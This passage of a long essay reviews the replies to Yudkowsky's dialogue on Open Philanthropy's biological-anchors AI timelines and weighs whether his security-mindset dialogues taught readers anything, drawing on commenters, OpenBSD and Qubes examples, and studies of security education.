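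## What happened when the people portrayed replied?

In "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines", Yudkowsky wrote lines for Open Philanthropy, a real grantmaker. Unlike his invented characters Alfonso and Trapaucius, it could object to what he had it say. About three weeks later Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, explained which of the lines he disowned. The exchange is the clearest test of how well Yudkowsky represents people who disagree with him.

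### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra wanted to know when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", which she defined as software that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. The world economy would then grow by 20–30% a year. Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so she made six comparisons with biology. The table gives her central assumptions, as a commenter quoted them in 2025 under Yudkowsky's later post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*.

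| Comparison | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Years for better algorithms to halve this |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain computes while a person grows up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 |
| Training a brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10³¹ | 3 |
| Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 |
| Training a brain-sized network, slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 |
| Training a brain-sized network, very slow feedback | 10³⁸ | 2 |
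| What all animal brains computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of ten trillion. Cotra gave each comparison a weight and left a 10% chance that no amount of computation would be enough with the ideas of 2020. She then projected how fast algorithms would improve, computing would get cheaper and budgets would grow.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how such a forecast produces a date. Suppose training needs 10³² operations and the richest project can afford 10²⁴. The project is short by a factor of 100 million, or about 26.6 doublings. Suppose also that the amount of computing a fixed budget buys doubles every two and a half years. If better algorithms halve the requirement at the same rate, the gap closes in 33 years. If they halve it every year, the gap closes in 19 years.

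Astral Codex Ten reported that Cotra's own calculation gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Why "Eliezer" rejects the method

Yudkowsky begins with Hans Moravec, who estimated that a human brain performs 10 trillion operations a second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed before 2010. "Eliezer" replies that the arrival of AI depends on three things: how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec's graph covered only the first.

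A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can give a computer that much power. "Eliezer" thinks that predicting its arrival by comparing computation is just as bad. People can see the mistake with energy because they know that brains and chips use it very differently, but they don't know how a brain uses computation or how the first advanced AI will.

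In a scene set around 2006, someone on the Internet tries to correct Moravec by counting the computation that evolution needed to produce the brain, about 10⁴³ operations. In 2020 Open Philanthropy corrects that figure by considering how people train neural networks. "Eliezer" thinks each of them has swapped one irrelevant quantity for another. He also notices that the forecast again puts AI about thirty years away, as the writer Charles Platt had said AI forecasts always do.

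Yudkowsky's most specific objection applies Cotra's assumptions to the past. If better algorithms only halve the computing power needed every two or three years, then programmers limited to the methods of 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go program using 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program. He clearly doesn't believe they could. The imaginary Open Philanthropy protests that its model fits the past very well, and "Eliezer" asks how. The dialogue replaces the answer with a note that "Eliezer cannot predict what they will say here", and "Eliezer" then says he isn't convinced.

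The joke is partly at his own expense, and few dialogue writers admit they don't know what the other side would say. But "Eliezer" still rejects the missing answer, with the general argument that people can always find a trend that fits the past once they know what happened.

### The imaginary Open Philanthropy and the real one

About half of Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) is quotations, because he had often been surprised by how people mischaracterize the work they criticize. He corrected some of the character's lines and accepted others.

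| Subject | The character's position | Karnofsky's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | Existing methods will probably lead to AGI, so estimates can rely on them | Cotra allowed for other methods | Corrected |
| Moravec | His date was obviously too early, perhaps from wishful thinking | His forecast was impressive for 1988 | Corrected |
| Status of the report | "Very Serious" | A draft for comment, still in several Google Docs | Corrected |
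| The date | 2050, with a wide range | One input among several; his own median was about 2060 | Qualified |
| Upper limit | The estimate gives at least a soft one | This is the main reason to value it | Accepted |
| The 20-watt comparison | No reply | Power would be worth studying under certain conditions | Missing from the dialogue |

The correction about deep learning matters most. The character calls the AI of 2007 "quaint and archaic" and says researchers now have the approach that will, in all probability, create AGI. Karnofsky quoted a section in which Cotra explains why her estimate could be useful even if they don't have it. She argued that by the time somebody can afford the expensive method she describes, somebody will probably have used either that method or a cheaper one. For dates as late as 2075, she expected her model to put the probability of AGI too low, because people would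 probably have found a different route by then. The character argues as though Cotra had never thought of this answer to the main objection "Eliezer" makes, so on this point Yudkowsky did build a straw man.

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him, and said he valued the method for the limits it sets on AI timelines. Cotra didn't go quite so far. In a passage he quotes, she says it is most reasonable to treat her figures as "a rough central estimate", since obstacles she had left out might delay AI as much as new methods would speed it up. Yudkowsky was therefore entitled to attack 2050 as a median.

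Karnofsky found only one exchange in the dialogue that dealt with an upper limit. The character asks whether its calculation at least provides one, and "Eliezer" answers that the method may not work at all. He suspects that the design behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving at about the level expected of a GPT-4, which didn't exist yet. The character then asks how he can also be sure that 2050 is too late, since the compute-heavy method might fail and AI could then take longer than Cotra thought. "Eliezer" makes a larger concession than Amber ever wins. He admits "there's some justice to that" and separates his claims, saying that the calculation reveals very little about timing and that he has his own reasons for thinking the dates are too late.

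Karnofsky answered the comparison with watts, which no character in the dialogue does. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, if it had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of consumption, and if nobody had a better measure. He thought computation met conditions like these and power didn't. This explains why someone might accept the comparison with computation but laugh at the one with watts, which "Eliezer" treats as inconsistent.

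One reader thought Karnofsky had in turn missed the point. The reader took Yudkowsky to be arguing that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in such different ways that the resources one search needs are a poor guide to what the other needs. Karnofsky replied that evolution was a minor part of the report and served mainly as an upper limit. He acknowledged that the comparisons were loose and that the argument needed some shared intuitions, which he found reasonable.

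### Did Moravec predict 2010?

Moravec didn't reply, but readers defended him. In the dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character suggests that he and the teenage Yudkowsky may both have been "motivatedly credulous". Karnofsky said he would have picked a later date, mostly out of general caution, but thought Moravec's 2010 to 2020 was a good guess for somebody writing in 1988 about a technology nobody had a plan for building.

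Others doubted that Moravec had made this prediction. In the comments under Yudkowsky's dialogue, Paul Christiano called its reading of Moravec "uncharitable". He quoted a passage in which Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. Christiano thought Moravec was forecasting AI itself for some time between those dates, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found that Moravec expected personal computers to match the brain in 40 years, in 2028, and machines to surpass people in every important way within 50.

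Yudkowsky had suggested in the same discussion that Moravec might have revised his argument between the 1988 and 1998 versions. This doesn't help Yudkowsky's case much, because Kokotajlo was reading the 1988 book. If Kokotajlo and Christiano were right, the forecast that the dialogue used as its first example of failure had not failed when Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue, and by 2026 it looked fairly accurate.

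### Filling in the blank

Karnofsky didn't supply the answer that "Eliezer" couldn't predict, but other commenters under Yudkowsky's dialogue came close. Carl Shulman argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human effort going into AI by only a few, so forecasters should study computing power most closely. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, asked him much the same question as "Eliezer". She asked whether more computing power would let an old game-playing method match AlphaGo, or let a chatbot in the style of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, match GPT-3.

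Mark Xu, another commenter, replied that each algorithm improves with more computing power only up to a point. In his view, new algorithms matter largely because they can use computing power that would be wasted on old ones. Christiano cited chess figures that showed both effects. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. But nobody could realistically run the 1995 software on enough hardware to play at the level of 2015, and by that standard software had mattered much more.

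The steady halving in required computing power may therefore apply only to repeating an old achievement, while "Eliezer" was asking how much computing power a new one would have needed with old methods. Transformative AI would be a new achievement, so his question is closer to the one Cotra needed to answer. Xu's reply could still be a good defense of her approach if researchers usually find better algorithms soon after they get the hardware to run them. Kosoy wasn't sure why the relationship between computing power and performance should stay the same from one algorithm to the next. None of these commenters was speaking for Open Philanthropy, but their discussion was probably more useful than a reply Yudkowsky invented for it would have been.

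### Humbali

Unlike Open Philanthropy and Moravec, Chris Humbali is an invented character. He often asks "what if you're wrong?" to argue that "Eliezer" should move his forecast toward Open Philanthropy's. "Eliezer" expects AI sooner, so he puts more probability on it arriving before 2050. Humbali says doubt should spread this probability out, which would push the median forecast of "Eliezer" later.

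Yudkowsky asks readers to decide whether Humbali is right before they go on. "Eliezer" then imagines somebody whose median forecast for AI is 50,000 years away. This forecast is far more spread out than Humbali's, but it implies only about a 1% chance of AI in the next thousand years, and Humbali agrees that anybody who gave that estimate would be overconfident. A more spread-out forecast can be a bolder claim, so uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether to move a date earlier or later. The argument is good, and it corrects a mistake that intelligent people might make.

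Humbali's arguments get worse. He says that uncertain people should move toward his own opinion or that of the people he spends time with, who exert "unspoken peer pressure" on him. People may well yield to such pressure, but they don't offer it as a reason.

A reader defending the dialogue called Humbali "the strawman character" but said that the simulated Open Philanthropy really tries to understand "Eliezer". When "Eliezer" jokes that an adjustable parameter must have helped the simulated Open Philanthropy arrive at exactly thirty years, it just says his name reproachfully. The reader took this to mean that Yudkowsky didn't intend the joke as a serious argument. The simulated Open Philanthropy also asks why "Eliezer" doesn't apply his general distrust of forecasts to his own views, and why he demands bold short-term predictions from others when his own beliefs also imply a median date.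 The reader was mostly right about the difference between the two characters, although the simulated Open Philanthropy's speech about quaint and archaic AI could have come from Humbali.

Near the end of the dialogue, Open Philanthropy asks whether Yudkowsky thinks it argues like Humbali. "Good heavens, no!" says "Eliezer". He explains that he recently met one effective altruist who seemed offended that he wasn't moving toward Open Philanthropy's view. One acquaintance is weak evidence to base a whole character on, but Karnofsky accepted the distinction between Open Philanthropy and Humbali, and agreed with "Eliezer" on the substance. He wrote that Cotra's report gave people who expected AI soon for unrelated reasons no argument for changing their minds.

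### Who was closer to the truth?

Yudkowsky could have misrepresented Cotra and still been right about her forecast. Since 2021, the forecasters have moved a long way toward his view. Cotra shortened her median to about 2040 in 2022. She later shortened it to 2031 or 2032, though for a milestone well short of transformative AI. In her 2020 model, the chance that anybody could afford to train transformative AI by then was only about 10%. Karnofsky, who had expected transformative AI around 2060, wrote in December 2025 under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that he now thought it more likely than not by about 2031.

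Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, pointed out in the same discussion that Cotra's definition is hard to meet, but his median estimate was still about 2045. The world economy is not yet growing at close to 20% a year, so nobody can say whether 2052 was wrong.

These changes support the claim that the dates were too late, but give less support to the claim that the method is worthless, because Kokotajlo used it to reach an early date. He went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each number to one he considered more accurate, and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, people must start with an intuition and look for numbers to fit it. Kokotajlo agreed that this often happens, but said that playing with the model had changed his own intuitions.

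The invented example above, where one assumption moved the date by 14 years, shows why Yudkowsky distrusts such models. The models can still be useful if people check each assumption separately, and at least one of Cotra's held up fairly well. In 2020 she expected someone to spend $1 billion training a single system by 2025. In 2022, a panel of "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million.

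Karnofsky seems to have been closer to right about how people would build powerful AI. He thought something not too different from GPT was a strong candidate, while "Eliezer" expected the GPT design to level off. By 2026 the leading systems had far surpassed GPT-4. Their design and training had changed a good deal, but they were still neural networks trained by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment that Cotra had assumed. Many also used "mixture of experts", a way of running only part of a network at a time, which "Eliezer" mentions as a possible improvement but doesn't expect to succeed. The line Karnofsky was keenest to correct, that researchers had already found the right approach, now looks more accurate than "Eliezer's" doubts about it.

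Yudkowsky's forecast is harder to score because he avoided naming a year. A commenter inferred a date of 2028 to 2030 from two half-serious remarks, one of them an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 2030. The commenter reckoned that Yudkowsky would have beaten Cotra if AI able to replace humanity arrived before 2037, and put the chance of that at about 55%. Yudkowsky answered that his real position was "I don't know", and that he had called her dates too late only because people insisted on a direction. That matches what "Eliezer" says in the dialogue. But in the same discussion Yudkowsky called the dialogue "clearly correct in retrospect", and later events can't easily confirm an answer of "I don't know".

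### Asking to be contradicted

Yudkowsky (2025) said this in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion he started on December 20, 2025, to be corrected. He explained that people kept asking him in private what had gone wrong with effective altruism, and he felt guilty about answering when those he criticized had no chance to respond. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists, particularly in Oxford, had overestimated how long AI would take and underestimated its danger, and that these views had controlled funding and crowded out saner ones.

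He also said he would change his mind if he saw evidence from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 that people who expected AI within 30 years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial funding or had Open Philanthropy's reputation behind them. Evidence that staff had discussed other opinions wouldn't be enough.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied to the part about Oxford. In 2017, he had asked well-known staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their forecasts without seeing one another's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. William MacAskill, whom Yudkowsky had apparently named as typical of the Oxford group, said he had been wrong about timing but that nobody should treat him as representative of the others. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have replied to either.

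Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made the most direct correction about funding in a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He thought Open Philanthropy had aimed most of its AI safety spending at cases where AI came sooner, or was more dangerous, than Yudkowsky's summary implied. He cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky said he would have given AI a lower priority if he had seen less than a 10% chance of it arriving within 20 years. Karnofsky added that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time planning for AI in ten, five or even three years.

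Another commenter, probably the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, accepted 30 years and 10% as a rough summary of Open Philanthropy's beliefs in 2020, but didn't think they had much effect on its technical grants. When he worked at a research center that Open Philanthropy funded, he once asked an Open Philanthropy staff member for an opinion, and the staff member declined to give one so that researchers wouldn't adapt their views to the funder's. The commenter also mentioned a later Open Philanthropy report that implied earlier dates than Cotra's. The report came out two months after ChatGPT, but somebody who had worked on it confirmed that its basic model existed by December 2021.

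Yudkowsky conceded some smaller points. He had suggested that superforecasters working for Open Philanthropy gave it the answers it wanted, such as a 1% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One commenter found that the figure was at least 5% in a tournament that seemed to be the source. Another pointed out that the superforecasters had expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy did, which suggested that they weren't trying to please it. Yudkowsky agreed that he should give more weight to the possibility that they had delivered "an honest terrible report".

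Yudkowsky gave up much less on the main charge. In his post he had compared Open Philanthropy to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship, who tells passengers heading for the lifeboats that the ship has a 10% chance of going down within a week. He told Shlegeris that planning for an early sinking excuses this man only if the passengers would have been worse off without him. Shlegeris asked whether the evidence he had just offered was therefore irrelevant to the belief that Yudkowsky wanted contradicted. The question was fair, since Yudkowsky had asked who controlled the money and was now asking whether it had done any good.

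The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt defended the reports as earnest attempts to reason in public. Yudkowsky accepted that they were earnest but thought people should aspire to more than "earnest error". He also said that the 2021 dialogue had roughly no effect on Open Philanthropy, and that he hadn't tried harder because he had expected this.

Karnofsky conceded that his old dates might count as bad. But he said that Yudkowsky's public hints about timing had been vague and hard to interpret, and he credited Kokotajlo, who had worked from Cotra's model, with having been more correct.

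## Did readers learn security mindset?

Yudkowsky wrote the two security-mindset dialogues to teach a way of thinking, and it is harder to tell whether they succeeded than it is for the 2021 dialogue, which he wrote to change people's minds about a forecast. There is plenty of evidence that readers picked up the phrase "security mindset", and a little that some of them can tell security mindset from ordinary paranoia in cases that Coral never mentions. There is almost no evidence that reading the dialogues made anybody better at designing secure systems or breaking insecure ones.

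### The phrase

Yudkowsky took the phrase from Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who had popularized it almost ten years earlier. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier contrasts good engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security people, who think about how to make them fail. His best-known example is a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants by mail. His friend was surprised that anybody would mail ants, but Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote down.

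LessWrong's *Security Mindset* page gives two different accounts of the concept. It first describes somebody who is always looking for exploits, which is close to what Coral calls ordinary paranoia. According to its later summary of the dialogues, a designer who only spots flaws can go on patching them forever, so she needs a positive argument that the system is secure. That argument should have few assumptions, each very certain, and a conclusion that guarantees something worth having. This summary is clearer than anything Coral says. But Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI, was the last person to edit the page, so it isn't good evidence of what an ordinary reader learned.

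The same page lists about fifty posts. Besides Yudkowsky's pair, seven have "security mindset" in the title, including one about hacking pinball scores. The highest-scoring post, from 2022, applies lessons from twenty years of software failures to AI alignment. The list also includes a meetup at a hacker convention in Las Vegas. People who discuss alignment clearly use the phrase often, but some may have got it from Schneier, and they can use it without understanding Coral's distinction.

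### New cases

Ben Pace said that reading exchanges like Coral's and Amber's had helped him, but readers' own examples are better evidence of learning than their reports that they benefited. A few commenters on the first dialogue gave such examples, though they didn't mean to test themselves.

Yoav Ravid wrote that Israelis who pass a security guard on the way into a shop often think and joke about how they could have smuggled in a bomb. He suggested that a whole culture had become a bit more security-minded in this one area. The shoppers are thinking like attackers, but Coral would call this ordinary paranoia, because they are imagining ways past the guard rather than asking what the shop has to assume for the guard to be any use.

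Tristanm came closer when he compared the ordinary paranoid to someone too modest to question experts. When a plan fails, such a person decides that he didn't apply the experts' principle strongly enough, and never considers that the principle might be wrong. This applies Coral's distinction outside computing, although it is hard to check whether tristanm was right about modest people.

The best example came from niconiconi, who had defended splitting a key among several trustees. The Tor Project, which runs a network for anonymous browsing, encourages its volunteers to use different operating systems so that a flaw in one won't affect them all. Niconiconi thought this helped only a little, because every volunteer still runs the same Tor program. To reach this conclusion, niconiconi had to look for an assumption that the separate defenses share, as Coral does with the seven keys. But niconiconi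 evidently already knew a lot about cryptography.

People also used the concept in arguments about AI. In a later LessWrong discussion, one commenter said that real security people follow a different rule, which is roughly to show a working attack or go away. By this standard, people who predict that AI will turn on its makers should produce an example or stop. Another commenter said it is reasonable to ask for proof when somebody claims a program has a particular flaw. But if the program's author says he is 99.99999% sure it has no serious flaws, the commenter argued, a critic can doubt him without naming one, because so many similar claims have turned out to be false.

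Others in the discussion tested the rule against real cases. Firefox's developers treated certain crashes as security problems because they presumed that someone could exploit them with enough effort, though nobody had shown how. Cryptographers were already holding conferences on how to resist quantum computers in 2006, when the most such a machine had done was factor 15 into 3 and 5. But someone pointed out that the Firefox developers could rely on tens of thousands of past attacks that began with similar crashes, while alignment researchers had no such record and didn't agree on what the real problems were.

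Most of these readers could tell an attack from an assumption, but they still disagreed about how worried to be about AI. One of them reported that the only security professional they knew who had read Yudkowsky's piece considered it a good description. This is a single secondhand report, but the professional was qualified to judge.

### Is it a talent?

Coral doubts that her explanation will work. She warns Amber that hearing the difference explained may not be enough to understand it, just as a person can nod along to everything a mathematician says about a proof without becoming a mathematician. She says the Internet would look very different if a handful of platitudes could teach people to design secure software.

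She thinks talent benefits greatly from practice, and that a child who picks up programming at five is no "untrainable genius". But she suspects that some people can't take an adversary's point of view at all, because they lack the ability or because some instinct turns it off. Her example is an amateur who invents a code called Fast XOR. He repeats a password until it is as long as the message, then combines the two with XOR, an operation that undoes itself when applied twice. When asked what might go wrong, he worries that the encryption is so strong that a user who loses the password will never recover the data.

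The encryption is very weak. XOR undoes itself, so combining the coded text with the original message produces the password. An attacker who knows just eight consecutive characters of the message, perhaps because all files of that type begin the same way, can recover an eight-character password. The inventor could have found this out in a few minutes by trying to read somebody else's file.

John Maxwell thought the dialogue might harm people who wanted to get better at security, because it presents the skill as something people either have or don't. He suspected ordinary paranoia and the deeper kind lie on a continuum, and he listed habits anybody could practice. The first was to spend time thinking about security. At one company where he had worked, attackers got in because an engineer used the standard command for printing text on a web page instead of the safe version. Searching the code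 for the standard command could have prevented this, but nobody did it. Maxwell concluded that most organizations would gain a lot from ordinary paranoia.

He also recommended keeping the principles that Coral dismisses as platitudes, such as refusing everything not specifically allowed, and collecting real examples of each. He thought it helped to enjoy breaking things. His most useful suggestion was to write a program slowly, read it through for mistakes before running it, and then count how many he had missed. This exercise gives the learner a score, which reading a dialogue does not, and he said it had improved his own work dramatically.

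Maxwell later made a cheekier argument under the sequel. Yudkowsky founded his organization in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI, and didn't immediately see that this was dangerous. If security mindset is present from birth, Maxwell reasoned, Yudkowsky can't have it. Maxwell later explained that he meant this as a *reductio ad absurdum*. The argument doesn't refute Coral's milder statements about practice, but it counts against her treatment of Mr. Topaz. She dismisses him because he needed prompting to think about what might go wrong, and Yudkowsky in 2000 would have had trouble passing the same test.

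One person who replied to Maxwell had often tried to explain a security point to someone smart and sensed that the gap between them seemed to be more than a lack of knowledge. Coral has the same impression, but neither could tell whether more practice would have closed the gap. Maxwell ended his long criticism of the first dialogue by granting that it did "a good job of communicating security mindset". He objected to Yudkowsky's claims about who could learn the skill, not to the description of it.

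### Coral checked by specialists

Coral praises OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, and says its developers treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. She thinks an unexpected crash matters even if no attacker can exploit it, because it shows that the developers were wrong about how their system behaves.

Vadim Fomin posted the correction for a friend, an OpenBSD enthusiast, who said that the system often crashes on purpose. As the friend understood it, OpenBSD rearranges its kernel, the core of the system, every time it starts. If an attacker guesses the arrangement wrongly, the machine crashes and restarts with a new one, so the attacker has to begin again. Suppose, to simplify, that the arrangement is a three-digit number and that each wrong guess shows the attacker how many of the leading digits were right. If the machine kept running, the attacker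 would need at most 30 guesses. If it crashes and picks a new number each time, every guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right.

OpenBSD also crashes individual programs. A program can declare in advance which system functions it needs, and OpenBSD shuts it down if it tries to use any others. OpenBSD also stops any program that tries to use an old formatting command that attackers can use to write to a computer's memory. Linux and macOS let programs use this command, though their manuals warn programmers about it.

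Coral was wrong about OpenBSD, and a reader who learned from her that secure systems avoid crashing would have learned the wrong lesson. But what OpenBSD actually does supports her principle better than what she describes. If a program breaks the limits it declared, its programmer was mistaken about what it would do, and OpenBSD stops it before anybody has to work out whether the mistake was dangerous. Coral recommends much the same for an AI that improves faster than its makers expected.

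Maxwell's argument with her about Qubes, the operating system that keeps programs in separate compartments, is harder to settle. He relied on an idea from his security course, the "trusted computing base", meaning the parts of a system that have to work correctly for the rest to be safe. Suppose somebody runs 20 programs, and each has a one in ten chance of containing a flaw an attacker can use. If any one of these flaws exposes the whole computer, the chance of exposure is 88%. If the attacker also needs a flaw in the layer between compartments, which has a one in 50 chance of containing one, the chance drops below 2%. But the program that handles the user's bank details is as likely as before to have a flaw.

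Qubes therefore counts against Coral's claim that designers must build every connected part robustly, but it follows her advice to depend on fewer assumptions. The commenter who defended her added that programs can leak secrets between compartments through small differences in timing, so he called Qubes a mitigation, not a solution. He also said he had failed to come up with anything like it and wasn't ashamed, because the idea was brilliant. He obviously knew a lot about security, so failing to invent a good design can't show that someone lacks the right mindset.

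Daozaich, the former security consultant, took Coral's example further than she does, without disputing her distinction. Even if a server stores only salted hashes, the user has to send it the password at every login. An attacker can steal the password with a fake page or by inserting hostile code into the real one. Daozaich wanted a login in which the server never receives the password, and he improved his design in stages.

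| Design | What the user's computer sends | What a thief can do with the server's password file |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary login | The password | Guess weak passwords |
| One-time hash | A hash that works for one login | Log in as anybody |
| Shared secret | A proof that is useless to a fake site | Log in as anybody |
| Key pair | Proof that it holds a private key | Guess weak passwords |

The one-time hash and the shared secret protect the password in transit, but whatever the server stores is enough to log in with, so they lose the advantage Coral values in hashing. Daozaich noticed this about the shared secret, imagined a dishonest system administrator taking the file, and switched to a key pair. The user's computer derives the private key from the password when needed, and the server stores only the public key.

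One reader's critique of ordinary logins is the best demonstration of security mindset in either discussion. He said he had judged the logins by aesthetics and intuition, and thought of specific attacks afterwards to justify his judgment. This supports Coral's claim that experts can't fully explain what they do. But he had learned the skill at work, before he read Coral's dialogue.

### Teaching it directly

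Schneier had wondered how much of the security mindset people are born with. He thought it was far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking, so he was curious about a course by Tadayoshi Kohno at the University of Washington. Maxwell noticed that the course came up right after the remark that best supported Coral's view, and asked why he was reading the dialogue instead of Kohno's teaching materials.

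Kohno made the mindset an explicit goal. The syllabus, University of Washington's *Computer Security*, says that students should be able to apply it to new products and technologies. In University of Washington's *How to think like a security professional*, he told them that he wanted to teach more than the technical material and that a class blog would play a critical part. Students wrote about security news or reviewed a product's security. According to University of Washington's *Example Security Review #4*, they had to contribute an article or a thoughtful comment every week for ten weeks.

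The University of Washington's *UW Computer Security Research and Course Blog* records that the class moved from the blog to a forum in 2010. Kohno was still teaching the course in 2024. Roesner and Kohno's *Computer Security & Privacy Educational Resources and Modules* also describes a science-fiction assignment in which students practice thinking about a technology, the society around it and what might go wrong.

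The main difference between Kohno's method and Yudkowsky's is that Kohno's students had to practice. They had to write something about security every week, even if it was only a comment on somebody else's entry, while readers of the dialogues can leave all the thinking to Coral. The assignments don't measure how much the students improved, but they are closer to what Coral says talent needs than anything the dialogues require of readers.

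A blog post from the same month, *Security is Mathematics* (2008), argued that universities already knew how to teach the mindset. Its author, who writes security software, thinks about how he would prove each piece of code correct, which makes him consider rare events such as a huge input or a connection that closes at exactly the wrong moment. This is close to Coral's idea that security rests on an argument with as few weak points as possible. He recommended four years in a mathematics department, but people who already think this way may be more likely to choose mathematics.

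Teachers have since tried other approaches. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) describes adding one lecture on systems thinking to a Purdue University software engineering course with 75 to 150 students. The students worked in teams of three or four on a semester-long project and had to list the threats to their own software. The instructor also rewrote the assignment to ask for fuller reasons. Those reasons help show how students think, much as Coral's exercise does when Amber has to say why her login system is secure. But the rewritten assignment makes the lecture's effect hard to isolate, because students may give better reasons simply because the assignment asks for them.

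*Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games* (Švábenský and Cermak, 2018) describes teaching undergraduates in the Czech Republic to think like attackers by having them build games about network attacks. Over three semesters, the students reported gaining a deep understanding of the subject, and classmates who played the games rated the games very highly. Like the praise for Yudkowsky's dialogues, these are opinions about the teaching, and they show that the students enjoyed it and thought they had learned something.

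A gain in security mindset is hard to measure when specialists don't agree on what it is. Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset*, found no common definition, so they interviewed 21 professionals who strongly identified as having it. The interviews pointed to three activities: monitoring for anything odd, investigating it to see whether it reveals a flaw, and evaluating how much the flaw matters in a larger context. They concluded that these activities develop in different ways. If they are right, somebody could learn one and remain bad at another, so asking whether the mindset is innate is too simple.

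Their description fits Coral only in part. She monitors and investigates, and emails that apparently go nowhere alarm her. But she gives less attention to evaluating flaws, including deciding that some aren't worth fixing, and more to redesigning a system so that a flaw can't matter. The professionals mentioned harms that she doesn't, including pressure on their mental health, tension at work and damage to their personal relationships. Because Schoenmakers and colleagues interviewed only people who said they had the mindset, they couldn't test whether such people were better at their jobs.

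Coral also says the skill is rare, and there is some weak evidence against this. *Understanding phishing discussions on stack overflow and information security stack exchange* examined what software developers on two question-and-answer sites write about phishing, the use of fake messages to steal information. It found that they questioned assumptions, thought like adversaries and considered how the parts of a system interact. But people who discuss phishing in their spare time are probably more interested in security than most developers, and good habits are easier to recognize in a conversation than in finished software.

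An earlier study described in *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* comes closer to measuring ability. It compared 12 measures of ability, personality and motivation with superiors' ratings of 139 people who worked in cybersecurity. Interest in learning was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.30 for conscientiousness, 0.29 for problem-solving and 0.23 for the ability to detect errors. Even the best measure accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in ratings (0.32 squared is about 0.10). Technical knowledge had no statistically significant relationship with the ratings.

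These figures don't suggest that one special trait separates good security workers from bad ones. However, the study didn't measure Coral's distinction, and a boss's opinion is only a rough guide to how secure someone's designs are. The same source mentions a finding that cybersecurity staff were more suspicious than other military personnel, and that those with more years in the job were even more suspicious. The job may teach people to be suspicious, or more trusting people may leave.

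### Yudkowsky's verdict

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a list of 43 reasons why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Near the end he considered why nobody else had written it. He said he had recognized these problems without waiting for anybody to argue him into them, and had a hard time feeling hopeful about researchers who needed a persuasive argument first. He thought the ability to do this was probably related to security mindset, but admitted, "I do not know how to train it into others".

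He added that reading the list couldn't make somebody a core alignment researcher, because that would take the ability to write it from scratch, unprompted. This repeats Coral's warning about the mathematician from nearly five years earlier, but here he was speaking for himself and describing what had happened. He said he had tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse. By his own standard, then, neither the dialogues nor anything else he had written had produced the successor he wanted.

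His standard is very demanding, and it measures several things at once. Someone who is good at finding flaws in a plan may not write a list like his because they disagree with his. In the discussion of "AGI Ruin", for example, one participant complained that effective altruists and rationalists had for years avoided thinking about the drastic step that the first project to build a powerful AI might have to take to stop others from building a dangerous one. A commenter replied that many researchers expected AI to improve gradually, with plenty of warnings and no single project far ahead, so they had no reason to plan for such a step.

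Another commenter had thought of the drastic step but kept quiet because they were afraid of giving bad people ideas and assumed that others with more mathematical ability were already considering it in private. They had apparently done the thinking that the first participant found missing, but nobody else could have known. Yudkowsky allowed for a similar possibility, that others had the knowledge but couldn't write it up comprehensibly, though he wasn't hopeful that this was true.

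"AGI Ruin" is therefore good evidence that Yudkowsky was disappointed, and weaker evidence about what his readers could do. It also provides no evidence about smaller gains. A programmer who read about Coral and then stopped storing passwords would have learned something useful, but Yudkowsky wouldn't have noticed.

### Does the skill fit machine learning?

Some people thought that readers who did learn security mindset might be worse off for it. In March 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, who put the chance of disaster from AI at around 5%, published a long list of objections to Yudkowsky's arguments. He saw no reason to expect intuitions from computer security to be a good guide to alignment research, since most human activities aren't like security.

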